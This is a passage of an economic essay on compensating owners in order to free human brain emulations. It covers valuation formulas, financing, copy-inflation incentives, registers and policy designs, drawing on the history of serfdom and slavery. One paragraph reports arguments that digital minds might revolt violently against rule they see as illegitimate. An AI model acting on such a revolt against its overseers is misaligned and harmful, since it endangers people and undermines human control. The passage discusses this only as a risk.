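Legal limits on copying also raise the price of an owned emulation. In his post on minimum wages, Hanson imagines emulations that cost $10 a year to run in a market where wages are $100. The limit that kept wages at that level would tempt people to run enslaved copies on hidden computers. Each hidden copy would earn its owner $90 a year, which is worth $900 at a 10 percent discount rate. Hanson would rather let wages fall. A government that wanted both to limit copying and to buy out the owners would do better to set the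 buyout price first, since the limit would make every lawfully owned copy more valuable.

Owners could also gain a surplus from any harsh practice that only they can use. Hanson calculates that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per hour of work as one that works eight hours and rests sixteen. If free emulations refused to end after a shift, and the market therefore paid $20,100 for a year's work, an owner who ended each copy after its shift could get the same work done for about $6,700. The surplus would be about $13,400, and the right to fill one such job would be worth $134,000 until other owners did the same and drove the pay down. Hanson thinks that free emulations would accept short lives too, in which case owners would not have this advantage.

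### Copy, hardware and template

Scarce hardware would also keep output high, but the machines' owners would get the money. Suppose there are plenty of templates but too few machines, so that each copy still produces $60,000. Template owners would bid for machines until they were paying nearly everything left after power in rent, so owning the worker would be worth almost nothing.

Machines might be very profitable at first. *The AI industrial explosion*, a 2026 analysis of how fast an automated economy could grow, estimates that a humanoid robot costing $30,000 could do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. At those returns, manufacturers would build more robots as fast as they could, and rents would fall unless something slowed production.

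A government that wants to free workers can leave the machines with their owners, who can rent them to the freed emulations. It therefore has to value them separately. Hanson expects emulations on energy-efficient hardware to spend about as much on renting it as on energy and cooling, so $10,000 of the $20,000 upkeep might be rent. That rent will not last, because computers keep getting cheaper. In a formal model, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, has computer prices halve every two years, which is a fall of 29 percent a year. For an income that falls by a fraction d every year,

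price = s ÷ (r + d)

If a machine rents for $10,000 in its first year, the rent falls 29 percent a year and the discount rate is 10 percent, the machine is worth about $25,000. If the copy running on it is worth $1,000, nearly all of the combined value is in the machine. An owner could also inflate a claim by leaving the rent out of upkeep. Subtracting only $10,000 for power from output of $20,100 gives an apparent surplus of $10,100 instead of $100, which would make a $1,000 worker appear to be worth $101,000.

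The $400,000 price may be too generous to the owner because it assumes a constant surplus. In Hanson's model, wages fall as fast as computer prices once machines do most jobs. If a copy's output and upkeep both fell by 29 percent a year, its surplus would fall at the same rate, and the same formula would give a price of about $102,000.

A running copy is worth little in itself to anyone who also owns the template. If it stops, the owner loses only what the copy had learned and the cost of starting another. The $400,000 is the value of being allowed to keep some copy in that job, and this right belongs to whoever controls the template. A copy that has learned something valuable is worth more, because the owner can save it as a new template.

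In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggests that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. The price of an emulation, though, depends on what it would cost someone else to make one as good. If a rival could scan and train an equally good worker for $1 billion, nobody would pay much more than that for the existing template, except to avoid the wait. A 10 percent annual return on $1 billion, divided among ten million copies, is only $10 per copy. Easy entry could therefore push the surplus well below even $100.

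Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the original brain. Nobody could then scan the same person again, so the template's owner would have a lasting monopoly on that mind. Storing the template would also be cheap. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* notes that a faster emulation needs more computing power but about the same memory. By the same logic, a template that is not running needs memory but hardly any computing power.

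A template can also earn more as the economy grows, because it can supply more copies. The income of any single copy does not grow in this way, since new copies compete with it. If a template's surplus grows at a rate g, then

price = s ÷ (1 + r) + s(1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)² + … = s ÷ (r − g)

At a 10 percent discount rate, a template that earns $1 billion a year is worth $10 billion if its income never grows. It is worth $20 billion if its income grows 5 percent a year forever, $100 billion at 9 percent growth, and $1 trillion at 9.9 percent. If growth equals or exceeds the discount rate, the total value of the template's future income has no limit, so the two rates cannot both last forever.

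Competition would also lower these prices. If income grows 9 percent a year but there is a one-in-five chance each year that a better template takes over the market, the $100 billion template is worth about $5 billion. Hanson expects an emulation economy to discard less productive workers faster than ours does, so this risk could be high.

### How growth changes the bill

The total price matters less to a government than how it compares with the economy's output. If the surplus is half of all output and stays constant, then

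bill = half a year's output ÷ r

At 10 percent, that is five years' output. But the discount rate would be higher in a fast-growing economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain this with the Ramsey rule for interest rates, r = ρ + σg, where ρ is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they may die before it arrives, g is expected growth, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to consumption that rises or falls. People who expect to be far richer next year have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest.

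An economy that doubles every month grows at a continuous annual rate of 12 × ln 2, or 8.32 (832 percent). If interest rates match that, compensation comes to 0.5 ÷ 8.32, or about 6 percent of a year's output. Future surplus is discounted so heavily that owners lose almost nothing by giving it up. The next table repeats the calculation for slower and faster growth.

| Time for the economy to double | Growth and interest rate | Bill |
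|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 35 percent | 17 months' output |
| 18 months | 45 percent | 13 months' output |
| 1 year | 69 percent | 9 months' output |
| 3 months | 277 percent | 66 days' output |
| 1 month | 832 percent | 22 days' output |
| 1 week | 3,600 percent | 5 days' output |

Hanson bases his estimate of monthly doubling partly on history. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he notes that the farming and industrial revolutions each made the economy grow between 60 and 250 times as fast. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, and he concludes that another such jump would cut this to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. His ratios therefore imply slower growth than he claims, and a bill of 4 to 18 percent of a year's output.

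Hanson gives a theoretical reason to expect faster growth in Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015). Today, each new machine adds less than the last because the number of skilled workers grows so slowly. If factories can make workers as quickly as machines, this limit disappears. That is a good reason to expect faster growth, but it does not by itself imply that the economy would double every month. Hanson's formal model, which uses deliberately cautious assumptions, has the economy doubling every 18 months.

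*The AI industrial explosion* reaches a similar result from American data on what 398 industries buy from one another. If every job were automated but technology did not otherwise improve, the economy could double in about a year, or about two years if people consumed part of the output. In Econlib (2016), Caplan objects that political, social and technological bottlenecks will prevent output from ever doubling even once a year. The industry data are better evidence than either a blanket denial or a pattern drawn from two past revolutions, though better technology could make growth faster. On those data, the bill would be 9 to 17 months' output, far more than 22 days' but much less than five years'.

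Hanson's assumption that interest rates would roughly match growth also needs checking. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that owners' wealth would grow about as fast as the economy and that interest rates would be "similarly great". In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) told an audience that if the economy doubled every week, so would their investments. Under the Ramsey rule, interest equals growth if σ is 1 and ρ is zero. If σ is 2, interest is at least twice the growth rate, and the compensation bill with monthly doubling falls to about 3 percent of a year's output.

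These bills cover only a constant surplus, such as the income from copies already running. If the government also had to pay for templates whose income would keep pace with the economy, it would have to divide that income by r − g. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, r − g is 1 percent however fast the economy grows, and the bill comes to fifty years' output. But monthly doubling could not last long enough to justify that price. Hanson expects the whole era of emulations to last only a year or two. If the templates' income kept pace with the economy for two years and then stopped, they would be worth about one year's output at the current rate.

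### The assumption that matters most

The price of a buyout depends most on how much a copy earns above its upkeep, and so on who is allowed to make copies. Raising a copy's earnings from 0.1 percent above upkeep to Hanson's figure of four times upkeep multiplies its price by 3,000. Raising the discount rate from 10 percent to 832 percent divides the price by only 83. Growth can make a template enormously valuable, but only if competition does not eliminate its surplus.

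If emulations produce 10 percent more than their upkeep, as Hanson guesses, the surplus is about 9 percent of output. If the economy also doubles every month and interest rates rise to match, all the running copies together are worth four days' output. If instead one owner controls each type of work, so that each copy produces $60,000 a year and costs $20,000, and the discount rate is 10 percent, the copies are worth nearly seven years' output. American slaves in 1860 were worth about nine months' output.

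## Whether a buyout of emulations could be financed and accepted

If all the owned emulations were worth four days of the economy's output, a government could buy them with a few weeks of tax revenue, but if they were worth nearly seven years' output, it would need a debt far larger than any government has ever carried.

Writers on digital workers have said little about buying out their owners. Hanson studied what emulations would earn. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) discusses copying, piracy and the inspection of private computers. Any detailed buyout plan extrapolates from works like these and from the nineteenth-century record. Animal law has a similar gap. *Animal Personhood, Property, And Compensation*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, points out that making animals legal persons would end their owners' property rights. Many Western legal systems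 treat that as expropriation, for which owners can often claim compensation, but the literature on animal rights rarely mentions this.

### Borrowing and taxes

A state could borrow the money, pay the owners at once and recover the cost by taxing the freed emulations. Suppose it buys a copy at the market price of s ÷ r, where s is the yearly surplus and r is the return that owners demand. It borrows at an interest rate b and never repays the principal. The interest comes to b × s ÷ r a year, so

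share of the surplus taxed = b ÷ r

If the state has to borrow at the same 10 percent that owners demand, the tax takes the entire surplus, and the emulation is free but has no more money than before. If the state can borrow at 4 percent, the tax takes 40 percent of the surplus forever, or 64 percent for 25 years if the state also repays the principal. Britain had a similar advantage when it borrowed at about 3.5 percent to buy out property that may have earned 10 percent.

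Owners demand a higher return than lenders to a government do, partly because the owners' income is risky, and a buyout moves that risk to taxpayers. If a better template takes over the market after five years, the freed copies stop earning a surplus, so the tax brings in nothing, but the state still owes the debt.

Fast growth raises interest rates, which makes the buyout cheaper, because owners discount their future surplus more heavily, but also makes it more expensive for the state to borrow. If the interest rate equals the growth rate, the state can refinance the debt forever without it growing relative to the economy. If the interest rate is twice the growth rate and the surplus is half of all output, the state must spend a quarter of output to keep the debt from outgrowing the economy, however fast the economy grows. In this case the state would do better to pay the owners from current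 taxes. If output doubled every month, the whole buyout would cost about eleven days' output.

### Whether free workers would produce more

The tax would be easier to bear if freedom made emulations more productive. In their essay for Windfall Trust, Salib and Goldstein argue that the higher productivity of free AI labour would eventually leave humans better off. Even if freed AIs consumed half of all resources, they write, humans would gain once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been with unfree labour. If free labour raised annual growth from 3 percent to 4, the economy would take about 72 years to become twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If free labour instead produced a single 18 percent increase, the economy would never reach that size.

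The main historical example is the end of Russian serfdom. In *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017) compared 46 provinces before and after 1861. Serfs made up 43 percent of the rural population in 1858, but the share differed widely between provinces, with 0.1 percent in Arkhangelsk and 83 percent in Mogilev. If freedom raised productivity, harvests should have improved more in provinces with a larger share of serfs. They tested this while allowing each province its own long-run trend.

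Provinces with many serfs might have been about to improve for some other reason. To rule this out, Markevich and Zhuravskaya used the earlier distribution of monastery lands. The state had confiscated most of these lands in 1764 and seldom gave them to nobles afterwards, so provinces where monasteries had owned many serfs had fewer private serfs a century later. The earlier distribution should have been unrelated to economic changes around 1861.

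In the average province, the abolition of serfdom raised the grain harvested per unit sown by 16.5 percent, equal to the gain from 39 years of ordinary progress. Industrial output rose by 48 percent. The revised version in the *American Economic Review* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya 2018) describes the gain as a partial catch-up with provinces that had relied on free labour. According to the American Economic Association's *This land is my land* (2018), the published estimates are 16 percent for agriculture, 37 percent for industry and 17.7 percent for GDP.

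Markevich and Zhuravskaya attribute the quick rise in harvests to the end of a ratchet effect. A serf who produced more one year could expect the landlord to demand more the next, so serfs had a reason to hold back. The emancipation law fixed what peasants owed, and they could keep anything they produced beyond that. Harvests improved only in provinces where landlords had been unable to commit to fixed dues before 1861.

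The second stage of the reform, in which peasants bought land with state loans, reversed some of the gains from the first. In a separate estimate, Markevich and Zhuravskaya found that personal freedom raised grain productivity by 35 percent and the land purchases lowered it by 15 percent. They trace the loss to communes that periodically redistributed land among households, which discouraged peasants from improving their plots. A state that taxes freed emulations could similarly discourage them from becoming more productive if it raises the tax whenever they earn more, so it would do better to fix the amount in advance.

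The Russian harvest figures are an imperfect guide to taxable income. They measure grain per unit of seed, because no labour records cover both periods, so freed peasants may have grown more partly by working harder. That would still have given the state more to tax, but would not mean that each hour of work produced more.

In the slave states of the American South, by contrast, agricultural output fell by about 33 percent between 1860 and 1880. Hornbeck and Logan explain the decline mainly by freed people choosing to work less. Brinkley (1997), in *The Decline in Southern Agricultural Output, 1860–1880*, also blames hookworm, which spread because the war had worsened living conditions. *The Post-Bellum Recovery of the South* (1976) gives equal weight to emancipation's effect on labour supply and to slower growth in demand for cotton, and least to the war itself.

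*The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) separates the effect of ending slavery from the other changes after 1860 by removing slavery from a model of that year's economy. Southern agriculture shrinks by 29 percent in the model, close to the real decline, but national GDP rises by 9.1 percent because freed people move north and into manufacturing and services. In reality many could not move so easily, and Allen and colleagues suggest this reduced the gain.

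Neither source of gain would necessarily apply to emulations. The Russian ratchet existed because landlords could not see how much a serf could produce, but an owner of emulations could find out by running trial copies, as Caplan suggested. The American gain came from freed people moving to places and jobs that slavery had closed to them, but an owner can already send a copy to any job in any country that allows ownership. Freedom seems most likely to raise output in work that depends on judgement, which trial runs measure badly. The Southern record is the better guide for uniform tasks.

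The table shows how each outcome would affect a state that borrows at 4 percent. It uses two earlier examples, a copy worth $400,000 and one worth $20,000, each with $20,000 of upkeep.

| Change in output after freedom | $400,000 copy: surplus, and share needed for interest | $20,000 copy: surplus, and share needed for interest |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 33 percent | $20,200, 79 percent | None, because output is below upkeep |
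| No change | $40,000, 40 percent | $2,000, 40 percent |
| Rises 16.5 percent | $49,900, 32 percent | $5,630, 14 percent |

The cheaper copy's results are more extreme because its surplus is a small share of its output. Competition would probably moderate them. If free copies produced more, other emulations would copy themselves until pay fell back towards the cost of upkeep, and most of the gain would go to their customers. If the free copies all worked less, pay per hour would rise. A cautious finance ministry would assume no change in output and raise part of the money from taxes on everyone.

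### Hardware for the freed

Compensation pays the owner but leaves the freed emulation without hardware to run on. A $25,000 machine for each of ten million emulations would cost $250 billion. If competition had cut the price of an emulation to $1,000, this would be 25 times what the state paid owners for the emulations. Guaranteeing three months of upkeep while they looked for work would cost $5,000 per emulation, or $50 billion in total.

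The United States faced a similar cost after the Civil War. Hornbeck and Logan calculate that giving 40 acres to each of 1.2 million freed families, at $13 an acre, would have cost about 15 percent of one year's GDP. Congress did not do it, and most freed people went on farming other people's land.

An emulation can wait more cheaply than a family can. If hardware needs rise in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes, a copy that agreed to run at a tenth of its usual speed would need only $500 for those three months. It could also ask the state to store it and restart it later, which would cost even less. Bostrom and Shulman propose preserving early AI systems so that society can compensate them when doing so is safer. They also warn that a universal safety net would soon require limits on reproduction, since every new copy would have a claim on it.

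### When owners would accept

An owner gains by accepting an offer above q × V + M, where q is the chance of keeping the property, V is its value if ownership were secure, and M is what the owner would pay to remain a master. For most owners of emulations, M might be close to zero. A pension fund with shares in an emulation company would care about the price, much as the London mortgage lenders did in 1833. Someone who owns a single emulation and deals with it daily may be harder to satisfy. *Tool vs Companion Digital Minds*, a post on Hanson's blog, notes that many people already want the freedom to enslave digital "tools" and treat them harshly, for instance by deleting them.

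Whether owners can keep their emulations depends on politics, and American law is moving in their favour. Several states have passed what Liebman (2026) calls nonpersonhood statutes. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* quotes an Ohio bill that would go further, barring AI systems from "any form of legal personhood" and declaring that they are not conscious. Owners who expected such laws to last would demand nearly the full value of their emulations.

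Voters who own no emulations could also block a buyout, as voters who owned no slaves did in Delaware. They might fear competition from freed emulations, though they would already be competing with them before the buyout. In Allen and colleagues' model, emancipation lowered the welfare of already free people by only 0.7 percent. Voters would have more reason to fear millions of new votes. *Personhood for digital minds is good* proposes giving digital minds, including brain emulations, the right to trade and the duty to pay for harm they cause, while leaving voting rights for later. Delaying the vote could help a government win support for a buyout, but freed emulations would have no say over their own taxes in the meantime.

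A state can lower the price that owners will accept by making ownership less profitable. Hornbeck and Logan observe that an annual tax of $360 on each slave would have forced owners to bear the costs they imposed, and that few could have paid it. A smaller tax on emulations would work the same way. If a copy's surplus is $40,000 a year and owners demand a 10 percent return, a permanent annual tax of $20,000 cuts the copy's price from $400,000 to $200,000. Owners would call the tax the first step in confiscating their property, and they would fight it.

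The workers might make ownership dangerous. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* argues that digital minds may revolt against rule they regard as illegitimate even if they share human values, since humans revolt against such rule too. Salib and Goldstein warn that conflict between humans and AI systems without basic legal rights could become catastrophically violent. The danger would reduce owners' resistance to a buyout only if they expected to suffer from the violence. Jamaican planters lived among the people who might rise against them, but shareholders could leave the public to bear most of the damage unless the law made them liable.

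Owners also have to believe that they will be paid. In a fast-growing economy, they could lose much of their compensation to delay, even if the government eventually paid the full sum. If the economy and the value of investments both doubled every month, a payment that arrived a month late would be worth half as much. Britain passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833 and raised the money to compensate owners in 1835. A state buying emulations would need to pay within days, or pay in assets whose value grew with the economy.

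### Copying to collect more

Suppose a government offers $1,000 for each emulation, and upkeep costs $20,000 a year. For $10, an owner can start a copy and run it for more than four hours, which is long enough for an official to count it. The owner makes a profit of $990 on each new copy, or $990 million on a million of them, and would keep making copies until the hardware or the government's money ran out.

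Fixing the total compensation limits what the buyer spends, but owners still have a reason to make more copies. Suppose ten owners with a million copies each are to split $10 billion in proportion to their copies, so each expects $1 billion. If one owner spends $10 million to double its copies, its share rises from one-tenth to two-elevenths, or about $1.8 billion. That gain comes out of the other nine owners' shares, so they copy too. If all ten double, each is back to $1 billion but has spent $10 million.

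To see where this stops, let F be the pot, a the number of copies one owner has and o the number the others have. One more copy brings that owner about

gain from one more copy = F × o ÷ (a + o)²

Each owner keeps copying until this gain falls to $10, at which point each has 90 million copies. The payment per head is then about $11, and the owners have spent $8.9 billion competing for a pot of $10 billion. A sole owner would have no reason to copy, since they would receive the whole pot anyway.

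The contest would create 890 million emulations for a few hours' use as evidence. If emulations are people, this is a bigger problem than the wasted money. Guaranteeing each one three months of upkeep would cost about $4.5 trillion, several hundred times the compensation.

### Registers, cut-off dates and hidden copies

Britain limited false claims by dividing its compensation fund according to existing slave registers. A government that expected to free emulations could likewise register them long before it made an offer. It would then free every copy but pay only for those on the register at a cut-off date. That date would have to fall before the public debate, because an owner who heard of the plan could double the number of copies within a day.

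A headcount is a poor measure of emulations because many copies run for only a few hours. The register could instead record the total hours that copies of each template worked over the previous year, and inspectors could check the totals against power and hardware bills. An owner who wanted to inflate the claim would have to pay for a year's extra upkeep.

The register would also establish who owned each emulation. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) explains that property law relies on tracing things to their owners, which is harder with AI systems that can copy and govern themselves. When nobody can trace abandoned property, the law may award it by accession, to the owner of something connected with it. Under that rule, the owner of a computer might claim a stray emulation running on it. An emancipation law would need the opposite presumption, that an emulation without a registered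 owner is free.

A cut-off date endangers the copies made after it. If the state pays nothing for them, their owner has no reason to hand them over and can delete them at no cost. Paying $9 for each late copy would avoid this. Nobody would gain by making another for $10, but an owner who already had some would rather surrender them than delete them.

Owners could also keep copies running in secret. If inspectors find one in ten hidden copies each year, the fine must exceed ten times a copy's yearly surplus to make hiding it unprofitable. The fine would have to exceed $1,000 for a copy with a surplus of $100, but $400,000 for one with a surplus of $40,000, so hiding is a bigger threat where emulations are valuable.

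Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to monitor any privately owned computer that could hold a digital mind, because an owner could otherwise imprison or abuse one unseen. They suggest sending in a digital inspector who reports any crime and then forgets the rest of the visit. They concede that cryptography could make some things easier to hide. To discourage large-scale illegal copying, they would consider limiting the political power of the copies, though this would penalise the copies for how someone else had made them.

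Owners could also send templates abroad, as slaveholders in New York sold people south, so an export ban would have to start at the cut-off date. Bostrom and Shulman observe that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. A government that took this view could demand the return of exported copies, but only from countries that did not treat them as software.

### Who should get the money

Compensation should go mainly to the template's owner, who collects most of the surplus, minus whatever an exclusive licensee has already paid for. The hardware's owner needs no payment because they keep the machines.

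Lenders are harder to deal with. When the Russian state bought land for the peasants, it deducted the landlord's debts from the price. According to Markevich and Zhuravskaya, a landlord without debts received the full value on signing, but one who had mortgaged the estate might get no money and lose the peasants' rent. The rent was usually higher than the interest on the loan, so indebted landlords delayed selling. For about 15 percent of former serfs, negotiations lasted until 1881, when a new law made the purchases compulsory.

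The same could happen with emulations. If a company owes $800 million on a template and the state offers $700 million, the lender would receive all of it, so the company would rather keep its workers for as long as it can, even if the lender wants to settle. The state could reserve a tenth of the payment, at the lender's expense, for owners who sign by a deadline, or it could make the buyout compulsory, as Russia eventually did.

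The person whose brain the company scanned may also have a claim, and its strength depends on the contract. Volunteers who took a single fee have already been paid. A volunteer who receives a royalty on the copies' wages profits from owned labour and has no better claim than a shareholder. Someone scanned without consent is a victim and should be able to collect damages before the owner receives anything. If the scan destroyed the brain, the copies may have a better claim to those damages than the heirs, because the copies remember being the person who was wronged.

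A state that buys a template must also decide who controls it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copies may all earn their living from the same skills, so one copy that sold its template to an employer could ruin the others. They suggest that related copies could hold some rights collectively, and that the law might restrict individual sales to preserve the incentive to invest in training. The state could therefore give the template jointly to all the freed copies made from it and require a vote before anyone made more copies.

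### Four ways to do it

The table compares four designs, using the example of ten owners with a million copies each.

| Design | Bill | Reward for extra copies | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-head payment of $1,000 | $10 billion if the register is accurate, otherwise unlimited | $990 each without a register | The treasury pays for every false entry |
| Fixed pot of $10 billion | $10 billion | A larger share, at other owners' expense | Honest owners may get too little to accept |
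| Purchase of templates | Whatever the ten owners negotiate | None | A seller can secretly keep a duplicate |
| Ban on ownership before any emulation exists | Nothing to owners | None, since nobody can own a copy | Developers may move to a country that allows ownership |

A per-head payment is simple, and owners know in advance what they will receive. With a good register, it could work where copies are all worth about the same, but it fails where their values differ widely. At $1,000 a head, the owner of an emulated cleaner worth $200 would gain $800, while the owner of an emulated patent lawyer worth $400,000 would go to court or hide the emulation.

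The fixed pot suited Parliament because it protects taxpayers from both false claims and bad estimates. But an owner deciding whether to co-operate cannot know how much they will receive until officials have counted everybody else's copies. This uncertainty would be much greater than it was in Britain, where owners could not quickly increase the number of their slaves, because emulations can be copied quickly. A single dishonest owner could reduce the payments to all the others.

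Buying templates avoids counting workers. The state negotiates a price for each template, frees all its copies and forbids the seller to run more. It deals with a few companies rather than millions of claims. Templates would be hard to value because their prices depend heavily on guesses about growth and competition, but the state could limit its offer to what a rival would have to spend to make an equally good worker.

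The more serious problem is that a template is a file, so a seller could keep a copy and give up nothing. No inspection can prove that no copy exists. The state could withhold the payment for ten years and cancel it if a copy appeared. But at a 10 percent discount rate, a payment due in ten years is worth only 39 percent as much to the seller as one made today, so the seller would ask for a higher price. In an economy that doubles every month, the delayed payment would be worth practically nothing.

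An early ban avoids all these problems because nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so nobody would lose an emulation. Kaplow's argument about transitions favours it, since investors who know the rule beforehand can choose not to invest in owned workers. Bostrom and Shulman come close to recommending such a law when they argue that nobody should use an AI for work without its informed consent if it can give it. They add that consent is not enough, because one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. A ban would therefore also have to limit debts and stop employers from threatening to switch off a worker's hardware.

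Companies would object that nobody will spend billions of dollars on the first emulation without the prospect of owning it. Governments could answer much of this objection by offering developers a capped share of the workers' earnings, or a prize. A $10 billion prize would be 0.25 percent of the $4 trillion that it might later cost to buy out ten million valuable copies.

Foreign competition is a harder problem. If one country allows ownership, developers may build the first emulations there and sell their work to everyone else. A country with a ban would have no owners to compensate, but its people could still buy the work of owned emulations abroad unless it also banned those imports. Britain, after freeing its own slaves, still let in slave-grown goods. From 1846 it phased out the tariffs that favored sugar from its colonies, and British consumers bought more from Cuba and Brazil, where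 slaves still grew it.
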